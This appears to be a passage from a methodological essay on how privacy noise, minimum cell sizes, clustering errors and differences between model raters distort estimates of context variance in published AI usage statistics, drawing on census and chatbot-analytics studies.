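A company could go further and put its whole privacy budget into the cluster counts, leaving analysts to add them up to get category totals. Kuo and colleagues found that this causes large errors at higher levels in the household-size tables they studied. Rates are less vulnerable than counts. If a category contains m clusters of n conversations each, adding up the clusters multiplies the noise variance of the count by m, but converting the count to a rate divides that variance by (mn)². The noise variance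 of the category's rate is then 2b²/(mn²), which is smaller than a single cluster's. Concentrating the budget on clusters therefore makes sense for a study of context variance.

The analyst can't tell from the overall ε alone how much noise variance to subtract at each level, because that depends on how ε is divided among the levels. With ε = 1, one rater-question and three levels, an equal division gives each cluster count a noise variance of 18, while the cube-root division gives 3.3. Subtracting the wrong variance could create or erase a difference between clusters.

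The census is more complicated still, because a geographic level's share of the privacy budget does not alone determine how noisy its counts are. Kazan and Reiter report that states received 35% of the budget for the 2020 redistricting tables, while blocks, the smallest areas, received only 4%. The Census Bureau also divided each level's budget among 11 sets of counts, and in the most detailed set the noise variance is about 10 for a state cell and 5 for a block cell. In another census product, the paths from the nation down to individual blocks use 43 different budget allocations, according to *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026). An analyst of such a release therefore needs the noise scale for each cell.

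### Census noise and health disparities

Health researchers have tested how these problems affect comparisons between groups. They calculate a group's death rate by dividing its deaths by its population, so noise in the census enters the denominator, much as noise in n enters a flagging rate.

Santos-Lozada, Howard and Verdery compared mortality rates calculated with and without the census noise. The rates changed more in less urban areas, and more for Black and Hispanic residents than for white residents. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* reports that in McCulloch County, Texas, the rate for Black residents was 24% lower under the older privacy method than under differential privacy, while in Clarke County, Virginia, the rate for Hispanic residents was 21% higher. The rates for white residents hardly changed in either county, so almost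 all of the error carried over into the difference between groups.

Such counties are extreme cases, and errors in opposite directions can cancel over a whole state. Li, Coull and colleagues (2023), in *Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping*, studied deaths before age 65 in small areas of Massachusetts and Georgia. They used three test versions of the new system, which the Census Bureau had applied to the 2010 census. With the original counts, the premature death rate in Massachusetts was 16% higher for Black than for white residents after adjusting for local poverty, and with the test versions it was 16% or 17% higher. The test versions did not change the conclusions about inequality in either state.

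Li and colleagues then simulated deaths with a known inequality to measure the bias directly. In Georgia, where 30.5% of residents were Black, the noisy counts performed about as well as the originals. In Massachusetts, where 6.6% were Black, the first version overstated the racial inequality coefficient by 3.9% on average and the second by 2.6%. Both versions systematically undercounted Black residents, which raised their apparent death rates.

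The first two versions used the same noise algorithm with ε = 6 and differed only in how the Bureau adjusted the noisy counts afterwards, so the adjustment alone must explain the change from 3.9% to 2.6%. Clipping raises the count of a single small cell on average, but these counts were too low. One likely reason is that clipping raises many empty cells, and forcing the total to match then removes people from occupied cells. An analyst who sees only the adjusted counts would struggle to predict even the direction of the error.

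In the third version, the average bias in Massachusetts was only 0.2%. The comparison is imperfect because the original 2010 counts were not exact either. The Bureau had protected them by swapping some households between areas and never fully documented how. The third version improved largely because the Bureau raised the privacy budget, ε, from 6 to 46.24. At that value, one person's record could change the probability of an output by a factor of about 10²⁰.

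## What minimum cell sizes and missing rare contexts do to context variance

Noise adds variance, which an analyst can subtract if the company publishes the noise scale. A minimum cell size removes contexts from the table, along with the variance they contributed. The estimate of context variance can therefore be far too low even if every published rate is exact.

### The rules in force

For the January 2026 Economic Index, Anthropic set a minimum of 200 conversations per country and 100 per region. It applied these minimums when combining the usage data with outside economic data, not in the raw file, which suggests they were meant for reliability rather than privacy. An analyst comparing countries can therefore start from the raw file and check how much the minimums change the result.

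Anthropic Insights has separate, unpublished privacy minimums. Anthropic also applies the minimum number of users to intersections of clusters and merges some clusters that are too small, so a published cluster can combine unrelated activities.

In the Economic Index files, rows labelled "not_classified" combine what the privacy filter removed with conversations the rater couldn't classify. Each task also has its own "not_classified" row. Suppose a task has 1,000 conversations, and the table lists 600 as successful, 340 as unsuccessful and 60 as not classified. The success rate is then between 60% and 66%.

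In Google's study of image conversations, Tucker-Ray and colleagues don't report how many clusters fell below their minimum of 50 conversations or how much use those clusters represented.

Anthropic's staff also removed or redacted some clusters by hand in the 2026 pilot with outside researchers. This affected 1.9% of Stanford's open-ended clusters, which held 4.3% of the conversations. The figures were 3.3% and 3.9% for Oxford, and 1.8% and 3.0% for METR. In all three studies the affected clusters were larger than average, so this review removes different contexts than a minimum size does. Some of the affected clusters described how users had got around Claude's safeguards, and a rater looking for misconduct would probably flag such conversations unusually often.

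### How much variance the missing contexts can hold

Let w be the share of conversations in the contexts that the company drops. Let m and V be the mean and variance of the flagging rate across contexts, with each context weighted by its number of conversations. The variance over all contexts is then

V(all) = (1 − w) × V(kept) + w × V(dropped) + w(1 − w) × (m(dropped) − m(kept))²

The first two terms average the variances within the two groups, and the third adds the difference between their means. An analyst who sees only the published contexts estimates V(kept), so the bias is

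V(kept) − V(all) = w × (V(kept) − V(dropped)) − w(1 − w) × (m(dropped) − m(kept))²

Suppose the published contexts cover 95% of use and have a mean rate of 2% and a variance of 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 1 percentage point). The other 5% comes from small contexts, such as bereavement or personal debt, with a mean rate of 20%. The published contexts contribute 0.95 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001 to the full variance, and the gap between the means contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.18² ≈ 0.0015. The full variance would therefore be 0.0016, or 16 times the published figure, even if every dropped context had a rate of exactly 20%.

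The dropped contexts probably differ from one another, which adds more variance. Rates with a mean of m can't have a variance above m(1 − m), which is 0.16 here because the mean is 0.2. The variance reaches that limit if the observer flags every conversation in a fifth of the dropped use and none in the rest. These differences therefore add at most 0.05 × 0.16 = 0.008, so the full variance lies between 0.0016 and 0.0096. The standard deviation is between 4 and 10 points, compared with the 1 point estimated from the published table.

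An analyst can narrow these bounds by assuming a highest plausible rate. If no context has a rate above 50%, the variance among the dropped contexts is at most 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.06, and the upper bound falls to 0.0046. The analyst needs a basis for the 50% limit, such as the rates in similar contexts in a public collection of chats.

Leaving out rare contexts can understate the variance far more than it can overstate it. V(all) is at least (1 − w) × V(kept), so leaving out 5% of use can overstate the variance by only about 5%. In this example, it could understate the variance by a factor of 96.

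This calculation weights contexts by use because a company may publish how many conversations it left out but not how many contexts they came from. Earlier calculations weighted all contexts equally, which can make the missing ones matter even more. If the published 95% consists of 19 equal contexts and the dropped 5% of 50 equal contexts, 50 of the 69 contexts are missing, and equal weighting raises the lower bound from 0.0016 to 0.0065.

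### What a published remainder adds

To calculate these bounds, an analyst needs the size and average rate of the dropped part. A remainder row provides both. An analyst who knows the two shares and the 2% rate for the rest can also calculate the dropped part's rate from an exact overall rate. Here the overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, which gives 20% for the dropped part. Rounding makes this much less precise. If the company publishes 3%, the true overall rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 3.5%, so the dropped contexts could average from 12% to 32%.

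If the company publishes neither a remainder nor a total, the dropped contexts could have any rate from 0 to 100%, and the full variance would lie between 0.0001 and 0.046. The upper bound is almost 500 times the lower bound, compared with 6 times when the company publishes the remainder.

A row like "not_classified" is less useful than a pure remainder because it mixes rare contexts with unclassifiable conversations. Suppose the row has an overall rate of 20%, and 40% of its conversations are unclassifiable and have the ordinary rate of 2%. The rare contexts then average 32%.

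A second observer doesn't solve the problem. The covariance of A's and B's rates, which estimates context variance without the interaction, splits the same way as the variance, except that the product of A's gap and B's gap replaces the squared gap in the last term. Suppose both observers average 2% in the published contexts, with a covariance of 0.0001, while A averages 20% and B 10% in the remainder. The gap term is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.18 × 0.08 = 0.0007. By the Fréchet limits, the covariance within the remainder can be anything from −0.02 to 0.08, so the full covariance lies between −0.0002 and 0.0048. The averages still show an interaction, because A and B differ by 10 points in the remainder but not in the published contexts.

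### Merged clusters

When a company merges small contexts instead of dropping them, their conversations stay in the table but the differences between those contexts disappear. If it merged all the dropped contexts in the example into one, the variance across the published rows would be 0.0016, which is the lower bound. In general, merging a group of contexts lowers the variance by the group's share of use multiplied by the variance of the rates within the group.

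Merging can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose two small clusters of equal size cover condolence letters and wedding speeches. A flags 30% of the condolence letter requests and 10% of the wedding speech requests, while B flags 10% and 30%. Both flag 20% of the merged cluster, so they appear to agree, although they differ by 20 points on each kind of request.

### When suppression depends on the observer

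So far, the same contexts have been missing for both observers because the minimum applied to the size of the context. If it applies instead to the number of flagged conversations, each observer's own verdicts determine which of its cells appear.

In the running example, suppose each context has 1,000 conversations and the company withholds any flag count below 80. The table shows the withheld counts in brackets.

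| Observer | Coding help | Legal advice | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (40) | 90 | 170 |
| B | (20) | (70) | 90 |

The published statistics include A's 90 flags for legal advice but omit B's 70, although both observers read the same number of conversations. The analyst can compare the observers only in emotional support, where they differ by 8 points. The average difference across all three contexts is 4 points, so this comparison overstates how much stricter A is than B by a factor of two.

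Treating the blanks as zeros makes the estimates worse. The same analysis of variance then gives 37.5 squared points for context instead of 22, and about 12 each for observer and interaction instead of 6 each.

A better method is to treat a blank cell as a range of possible counts. An analyst who knows the minimum cell size can infer that B's count for legal advice is between 0 and 79, so the gap between the observers there is between 1.1 and 9 points. The gap in emotional support minus the gap in legal advice is therefore between −1 and 6.9 points. The true difference is 6 points, but the table doesn't establish that the gap is larger in emotional support.

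If the minimum cell size is secret, it can be no larger than the smallest published count, and in a table with thousands of cells it is probably close to that count. This works only for minimums on conversations. Anthropic also has a minimum number of users, so a cell with 500 conversations could be missing because they all came from five people.

As in Google's country rankings, small contexts can appear only if their rates are high. With a minimum cell size of 80 conversations, a context with 1,000 conversations needs a rate of at least 8% to appear, and a context with 500 needs at least 16%.

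Chance has a similar effect on contexts near the limit. If B's long-run rate in a context is exactly 8%, B flags at least 80 of 1,000 conversations in about half of all samples. The cell appears only in those samples, where its rate averages about 8.7%.

Google's rankings include a country only if more than 100 of its conversations show the feature, so a country needs more conversations to qualify when the feature is rarer. The highest listed rate for meme-style requests is 0.7%. A country with that rate needs about 14,000 conversations, and all ten countries in the ranking have large populations. At the 62% rate for requests that include people, about 160 conversations are enough, and Suriname appears in the ranking. A country with 3,000 conversations and a meme rate of 3% would be left out because it would have only 90 such requests, even though its rate would be about four times the highest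 one listed. A rater that recognised memes twice as often would halve the number of conversations a country needs, so the list of countries depends partly on the observer.

### Recovering a withheld cell by subtraction

An analyst can sometimes calculate a withheld count exactly. If the company publishes that B left 930 of the 1,000 legal-advice conversations unflagged, B must have flagged 70. For a yes-or-no question, withholding the count for one answer therefore hides nothing unless the company also withholds the other count or the total.

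Totals across the table can have the same effect. Observer A flagged 300 conversations overall, and subtracting the published 90 and 170 leaves 40 for coding help. If the company also publishes the two observers' combined total of 160 flags in legal advice, subtracting A's 90 leaves 70 for B. Subtracting B's other two counts from its total of 180 then leaves 20 for coding help, which completes the table.

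An analyst can recover a withheld cell this way if it is the only one missing from a row or column with an exact total, or becomes the only one after they fill in others. With B's total alone, the analyst would know only that coding help and legal advice have 90 flags in total. Since each count is below 80, each must be between 11 and 79. Statistical agencies often withhold a second cell in the same row to create this uncertainty.

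The totals also have to cover the same conversations. In Anthropic's pilot, each study had its own random sample, so subtracting one study's counts from another's would not recover any missing counts. A "not_classified" row often gives only an upper limit on a missing category's count, because the row can also include unclassifiable conversations.

Recovering B's 70 flags for legal advice would not be a harm under Anthropic's rule, because the number exposes no identifiable person, small group or organisation. Subtraction would become harmful if it narrowed a sensitive cell to a few people whom an outsider could identify. Anthropic sets no fixed number for this, and considers narrowing a cluster to twenty real people much more serious if they want advice on ending a relationship than if they like swimming. An analyst can therefore fill in broad contexts such as legal advice without causing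 harm in Anthropic's sense, but may not be able to do so for the rare and sensitive contexts that could contribute most to the missing variance.

### Rare topics in Urania

In systems with differential privacy, rare contexts can disappear even earlier, when the system forms its clusters. In 2025, Liu and colleagues measured this by running one such system, Urania, on a public collection of chats with four privacy budgets. They compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio that had no formal privacy guarantee. Their measure, topic coverage, is the share of topics in the Clio-style summaries that also appeared in Urania's.

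The total budget in the table includes 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for building the keyword list.

| Budget for clustering | Budget for keywords in clusters | Total ε | Clusters | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No privacy | Unlimited | Not given | 0.907 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | About 3,700 | 0.723 |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | About 3,300 | 0.461 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | Not given | 0.271 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | About 300 | 0.078 |

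The first reduction in the budget, from 17 to 14, removed 11% of the summaries but 36% of the coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain types of conversation, but they couldn't tell from their evaluation which topics had disappeared, so an analyst can't tell whether those topics had unusual flagging rates. Even the tightest setting had a total ε of 5, well above the value of 1 that many experts recommend.

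Part of the cause is that private k-means finds fewer usable centres as the privacy budget shrinks and places many of them far from any real conversations. Urania still assigns every conversation to its nearest centre, so a lost topic may end up inside a larger cluster. When this happens, the bias resembles that of merging, with no remainder row to reveal it.

Liu and colleagues' other quality measures did not reflect the loss. The average similarity between each Urania summary and the closest Clio-style one was 0.750 at the loosest privacy budget and 0.774 at the tightest. This average includes only the summaries that survived, so missing topics don't lower it. A language model that compared pairs of summaries rated Urania's better in 62% to 70% of cases.

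At the second-loosest budget, coverage was 0.461 with a keyword list based on word frequencies and 0.589 with one whose words a language model had proposed.

### What the 2026 systems achieved

Cohen and colleagues built Calliope partly to avoid this sharp drop, but its privacy budget also creates a minimum size. When Calliope builds topics from keywords, it keeps a keyword only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold that rises as the budget shrinks. If each conversation can contribute five keywords and δ is one in a million, the threshold is about 13 conversations when this step has a budget of 10, about 80 at a budget of 1, and nearly 800 at 0.1.

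The prompt that creates Calliope's topics prohibits an "Other" category and allows a few unusual keywords to be left out. But when the model later sorts the conversations, it can choose "Other". The system then looks for topics among the "Other" conversations at the next level, where a rare topic no longer competes with the most common ones. Analysts would have the remainder they need if the company published the noisy size and flagging rate of the conversations still left over.

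Cohen and colleagues compared Calliope and Urania on six public datasets at privacy budgets of 0.1, 1 and 10. A language model given a few texts from one cluster matched them to the right description much more often with Calliope, even though Urania's total budget in these tests was twice the stated value. But the tests measured only how coherent the clusters were and how well the descriptions fit them. They didn't include a coverage figure comparable to Urania's 0.078, so they don't show how many rare topics Calliope keeps.

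*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring this. Its system turns analysts' questions into attributes, such as the topic or the user's intent, and sorts conversations into up to three levels of categories for each attribute. Some categories come from the conversations and have to pass a privacy threshold. A language model then suggests others from general knowledge. The suggested names reveal nothing about private conversations because they don't come from them, so the system can keep a suggested category with a noisy count of only 10. In a test on WildChat with ε = 1, suggested categories held 38% of the conversations at the most detailed level.

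To evaluate SHIP, Chen and colleagues had a language model write a report from reference data and measured the share of its findings that the protected release also supported. On WildChat, the share was 85% to 89% for SHIP and 6% to 18% for Urania, at budgets from 1 to 10. Much of this advantage comes from using explicit categories at all, since a simpler method, in which a model listed broad categories without seeing the data, reached 74% to 76%. On invented chats with known answers, the simpler method reached 36% to 42%, compared with 66% to 78% for SHIP, so SHIP's extra detail seems to help. Chen and colleagues warn that their reference data may favour SHIP because both use three levels of categories.

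SHIP puts categories that are too rare into "other" and conversations without the attribute into "none". On WildChat, these two groups together held 5% to 16% of conversations, depending on the level and the budget. If a remainder holds 16% of use instead of 5%, and its mean rate is still 20%, the gap between the variance bounds grows from 0.008 to 0.026.

Unusual combinations of topics are harder to keep than single topics. In one test conversation, the user moved from programming to finance, chemistry, a lawsuit and history, but SHIP recorded only programming. Similarly, Anthropic Insights puts each conversation into a single cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A conversation about both custody and loneliness would therefore count in only one of these contexts.

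Razeghi fixes a list of concepts before looking at the private data, so the system doesn't need to discover contexts. One version adds noise to the total for every concept, then publishes only the largest totals. This selection is post-processing, so the company could publish every total with the same privacy guarantee. The totals for rare concepts would be very noisy, but an analyst can subtract known noise variance. If a row is missing, the analyst can only calculate bounds. A fixed list also prevents a rare context from passing the minimum in one clustering run and disappearing in the next.

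### What higher minimums protect

Companies have privacy reasons to raise their minimums further. The Imperial College team that audited Anthropic's pilot release, with $1,000 in Claude credits, identified no users. However, it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially so that only extremely widely used tools could be recognised.

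The audit doesn't settle how safe such releases are. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that summaries protected by minimum sizes and language-model filters can leak sensitive information, using a local copy of the system and invented medical chats. They argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, while Anthropic considers stronger attacks possible but far too difficult for what they would reveal.

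How much data a higher minimum removes depends on how use is spread across contexts. For example, 100,000 conversations might fall into 2,000 contexts, with the second-largest context half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size of the largest, and so on. A minimum of 50 conversations per context would then leave 244 contexts and withhold 26% of conversations. A minimum of 200 would leave 61 contexts and withhold 43%.

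The company could recover the 244 contexts by sampling 400,000 conversations instead. At the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated for Clio, this would cost about $150 more. But it would undo the extra protection, because a tool with a given number of users would appear four times as often in the sample and could pass the higher minimum. A remainder row avoids this trade-off because it combines many small contexts and would easily pass either minimum. With one such row for each observer, an analyst could at least calculate how much variance might be missing.

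## When a model both draws the contexts and does the judging

Every calculation so far has taken the contexts as given, but in a cluster release a model draws them. It writes a short summary of each conversation, and the summary determines which cluster the conversation joins. If the same model also judges the conversation, its mistakes as an observer can look like differences between contexts. Replacing the observer also changes the summaries, so A and B may have different contexts as well as different verdicts.

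Suppose a sample contains 2,000 conversations in which the user asks about custody after a divorce and mentions feeling alone. A flags 200 of them for flattery, and it tends to describe the conversations it flags as searches for reassurance. As a result, half of the flagged conversations are placed in the emotional-support cluster, compared with a quarter of the other 1,800. A's flattery rate is then 100 out of 550 in emotional support (18.2%) and 100 out of 1,450 in legal advice (6.9%). The table shows this gap of 11 points even though all the users asked for the same kind of help.

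A second observer, B, can expose part of this error if it judges the same conversations in the same clusters. Suppose B also flags 200 conversations. If B's judgments are unrelated to A's, B flags about 10% of each cluster, and A's gap is counted as interaction. If B flags half of the conversations that A flags, it flags 13.6% of one cluster and 8.6% of the other, and some of the false gap is counted as context variance. The more the two observers agree about individual conversations, the harder the error is to detect.

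### How open-ended clusters mislead

In August 2026, Anthropic published its guidance for research partners on interpreting open-ended clusters. It first discusses questions that force a model to make a judgment. A model that has to state every user's attitude to running will report one, even if the user only asked for book recommendations. A model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however minor.

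Suppose A's question about flattery has this fault, and A flags a tenth of the conversations it would otherwise have passed. Its rates rise from 4%, 9% and 17% to 13.6%, 18.1% and 25.3%, while B's stay the same. The estimated observer variance rises from 6 squared points to 83. Context variance falls from 22 to 19.8 and interaction from 6 to 4.1, because A's rates rise most in contexts with little flattery, where there are more conversations left to flag by mistake. If A flagged everything, its rate would be 100% in every context. False flags may also be more common in long personal conversations, which give a model more material for a forced verdict. That would add to the interaction, or to context variance if both observers did the same.

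Cluster names can also make conversations sound worse than they were. Anthropic's prompt for naming clusters slightly favours names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to mention even minor issues. It can label agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The name also tends to reflect the most worrying conversations in the cluster.

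An analyst who treats a cluster's name as a judgment on every conversation in it will greatly overestimate context variance. Suppose there are ten clusters of equal size, two with a flattery rate of 30% and eight with a rate of 5%. The variance between them is 100 squared points. If the names of the first two mention flattery and the analyst counts every conversation in them as flattery, and none in the others, the rates become 100% and 0%, and the variance rises to 1,600. Anthropic advises against using such clusters to measure how often a behaviour occurs.

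Differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters. If emotional support makes up three of the five clusters, all with identical rates, an analyst who weights clusters equally gets a context variance of 17.3 instead of 22. Weighting clusters by their number of conversations prevents this. Small topics can also share a cluster, which hides the differences between them.

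Anthropic also warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. One run might put the 250 divorce conversations from the earlier example in legal advice, giving A a rate of 10.6% there, while another leaves them out and gives 9%. An analyst comparing two releases could mistake this difference for a change in the AI system. If A and B each have their own run, the rows of their tables won't match. The analyst can still compare their overall rates, which don't depend on the clusters, but can't separate context variance from interaction.

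Finally, roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each conversation counts in only one cluster. This mixes conversations about different topics in the same cluster, which usually reduces both context variance and interaction. To estimate the reduction, an analyst needs to know how often conversations end up in the wrong context.

### How accurately Clio sorted topics

Tamkin and colleagues measured Clio's accuracy in 2024 with artificial conversations whose topics they knew. They chose 20 broad categories and had Claude invent narrower topics and opening messages for each, then continue the conversations. This produced 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without using the categories, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged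 from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

On a second set of 19,488 chats about harmful or unethical topics, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the drop to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness, which also lowered the quality of the test chats. They checked 5,904 cluster assignments by hand and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

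The test was easier than real use in two ways. First, Clio received the correct list of broad categories for the last step. When it had to create its own, it split most of the conversations about literature between a cluster on literary works and one on global politics, culture and society. Second, each test chat started from a single topic, so the test probably included few conversations like the one about custody and loneliness. Such conversations caused most of the errors in the separate check of 200 summaries. Summaries that left out some of the user's requests typically included the more harmful ones. A topic can therefore look more harmful partly because the model sorted conversations by harm.

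### What misassignment does to the variance

Suppose two contexts are equally large, and a share m of the conversations in each ends up in the other, whatever the observer's verdict on them. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the first context's published rate is

(1 − m) × p₁ + m × p₂

The same formula with p₁ and p₂ exchanged gives the second rate. Subtracting one from the other gives

published gap = (1 − 2m) × true gap

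The variance depends on the square of the gap, so it is multiplied by (1 − 2m)². The table applies this to A's 13-point gap between coding help and emotional support, using the error rates from the tests of Clio.

| Error rate m | Source of the figure | Published gap | Fall in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Assignments checked by hand | 12.2 points | 12% |
| 6% | Ordinary test chats | 11.4 points | 23% |
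| 16% | Harmful or unethical test chats | 8.8 points | 54% |

The interaction shrinks in the same way. The gap between A and B is 6 points larger in emotional support than in coding help, but at m = 0.06 the table would show a difference of only 5.3 points. Observer variance is unaffected, because moving conversations between two equal contexts doesn't change either observer's average.

The same error rate reduces the variance less when there are more contexts. If there are K equal contexts and the errors spread evenly over them, the factor is 1 − mK/(K − 1) instead of 1 − 2m. With 20 contexts and m = 0.06, the variance falls by only 12%.

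Misassigned conversations distort the rates in rare contexts more than in common ones. Suppose coding help has 10,000 conversations, emotional support has 1,000, and 6% of each are misassigned to the other. Emotional support then consists of 940 of its own conversations and 600 about coding, so A's rate there drops from 17% to 11.9%. The rate in coding help stays close to 4%, and the gap between the two contexts shrinks from 13 points to 7.9.

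An analyst who knows m can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the published gap by 1 − 2m. This works only if the errors are unrelated to the verdicts. In the custody example, A's view of a conversation influenced which context it was assigned to, and this created a gap instead of shrinking one.

### How much model raters differ

Clio's accuracy figures apply to topics. Anthropic points out that the 2024 paper didn't validate questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state, so its figures don't support results about either. The closest test compared human and Claude scores for how harmful 200 conversations were, and found a rank correlation of 0.84. As with METR's time estimates, the correlation doesn't measure how strict Claude's scores are compared with the human ones.

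Studies from 2026 show that models judging the same material can differ greatly in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese school essays three times each. On a 1,000-point scale, the models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Yet all 12 models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so choosing a rater by its correlation would not have revealed these differences.

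General strictness accounted for 16.7% of the variance in single essay scores. Its share is larger when scores are averaged, because averaging reduces the differences between individual items but leaves a rater's strictness in place. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, three models judged whether 141 AI responses were safe, and strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall average. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that strictness has a share above 94% on MT-Bench when a single judge scores the answers. Published usage rates are also averages, so an overall flagging rate from one model may depend more on which model does the rating than on the sample size.

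Comparisons between contexts depend instead on the interaction between rater and context. If we treat essay topics as contexts, Sunkavalli's results are reassuring, because the interaction between rater and topic made up only 1% of the variance. Disagreement about individual essays made up 14.3%, but this largely averages out over many essays. But the eight topics all came from the same exam and used the same marking scheme, so they had much more in common than coding help and emotional support do.

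Safety judgements show a much larger interaction. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whether AI responses were harmful, using 12 wordings of the same instruction. The wording changed the harmful rate by up to 39.6 points for requests involving copyright, but by only 3.5 points for cybercrime. The two categories had similar average rates, 17.5% and 15%, so the difference in sensitivity isn't just due to how common harmful responses were. Zhang suggests that copyright cases are more open to interpretation, such as when a response paraphrases a protected text. The boundary between flattery and kindness may be just as unclear.

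For one of the AI systems tested, the harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording. It varied by up to 20.1 points even among instructions that differed only in surface phrasing. This is compatible with the study of 141 responses, where wording by itself explained less than 0.5% of the variance. The combination of wording and model explained 12.4% in that study, which means that a new wording made some models stricter and others more lenient, so the shifts largely cancelled out across models. Zhang's experiment used only one model, so shifts caused by wording could not cancel out in this way.

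*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports the same pattern for different ways of instructing a judge. The instruction method explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, and its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%. The judge alone explained 8.7% overall, but 0.6% for translation and 43.8% for summaries. An analyst therefore can't apply a figure for observer variance from one kind of task to another.

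A new version of a model can also be stricter or more lenient than the last. In Sunkavalli's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored essays 45 points higher on average than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic switched from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 between two editions of its Economic Index. The essay scores show that this switch can change results even when the material stays the same, but they don't show how much it affected the index.

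### Fixed categories and a way to answer "nothing"

To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends asking questions with a fixed set of answers and using open-ended clusters only to explore what each category contains. If the contexts are also a fixed list, A and B can fill in the same rows every month. The company can estimate m by comparing the model's choices with human labels. If the model is wrong on 6% of 200 labelled chats, m probably lies between 3% and 9%. Correcting a published gap of 11.4 points would then give a true gap of 12 to 14 points.

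A fixed list of contexts leaves out any that nobody expected, and a model still has to sort the conversations. The company could therefore have a separate model sort them using only the user's messages. That model would never see the flattering reply, so the reply couldn't directly affect which context it chose. The user's later messages could still reflect the reply. Using only the first message would avoid this but would miss topics that came up later.

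Anthropic's remedy for forced verdicts is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to have a separate classifier select the relevant conversations first. Shao and colleagues used both methods in the Stanford study. They found that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of conversations, excluding the 30% in which a model decided that the user wasn't trying to learn. The share of all conversations is 47%. The selection is itself an observer's judgement, so two raters may calculate their percentages from different sets of conversations. Comparing the raters requires rates out of all conversations.

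Shao and colleagues also noticed that the model tended to choose 3 on scales from 1 to 5. This tendency pulls the average for every context towards the same value, which shrinks context variance. They changed three of the scales to run from 1 to 6, which has no middle value. This discourages the tendency but also forces the model to lean one way when a conversation gives no reason to.

### Repeated runs

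Running the same rater again shows how much of the variation comes from the model's own inconsistency. This was 7.8% of the variance in Sunkavalli's essay scores, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in its scores to differences between repeated judgements of the same question. Sunkavalli found that the study's temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model.

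The company could also repeat the clustering while keeping the verdicts fixed, and calculate the context variance each time. If the variance changed substantially between runs, it would depend on where the model drew the boundaries.

Repeating a run can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 models met a conventional standard of consistency with a single run, even though some of them scored far below the human average. Averaging more runs would only have made those low scores more stable.

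### Rehearsing on public chats

Someone has to read the conversations to find consistent errors. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks. In the 2026 pilot, outside groups couldn't revise theirs this way on Claude conversations, because every new dataset would have needed another privacy review. They practiced on WildChat instead.

The rehearsal didn't catch every faulty question. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had led to misleading cluster descriptions. Shao and colleagues couldn't check their labels on Claude conversations either, and they expect a small number to be wrong.

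A rehearsal on public chats measures the rater's errors only in the contexts those chats contain, and WildChat's mix of uses differs from Claude's. If Zhang had tested the 12 wordings only on cybercrime, they would have seemed nearly interchangeable, and their differences would have appeared only when the model judged copyright cases.

### Checking against recorded facts

Some judgements can be compared with facts recorded independently of the model. METR, for example, has compared Claude's time estimates with developers' known completion times, but Anthropic's summary of the early results doesn't give the strength of the correlation.

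Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) tested Claude's time estimates in two ways. The first test compared estimates from several prompt wordings on 1,800 conversations that users had agreed to share, and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale. The second compared Claude's estimates for 1,000 software tasks with the time developers had recorded. This correlation was only 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates, so agreement between wordings was a poor guide to accuracy. But the second test was hard because Claude saw only the title and description of each task.

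Claude also overestimated the time for short tasks and underestimated it for long ones, which makes tasks look more alike than they are. If, on the logarithmic scale, the estimates differed between tasks by only half as much as the true times, the estimated variance between tasks would be a quarter of its true size.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes the other test. GPT-5 read shortened transcripts of METR staff using Claude Code, and its time estimates correlated at 0.83 with 34 human estimates. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, and usually too high. The correlation is much higher than 0.46, but it measures agreement with people's estimates rather than recorded times, and 26 of the 34 estimates came from staff judging their own work.

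For Claude Code, Anthropic could also compare labels with automatic logs. Of the sessions a model labelled as creating or changing code, more than 90% showed code changes in the logs. This suggests that false positives are uncommon, though it doesn't show how many code changes the model missed. A company can run this check on every session without anyone reading a transcript, but only for behaviour that the logs record. They don't record whether a reply was flattering, so people would still have to read conversations to check A and B on that question.

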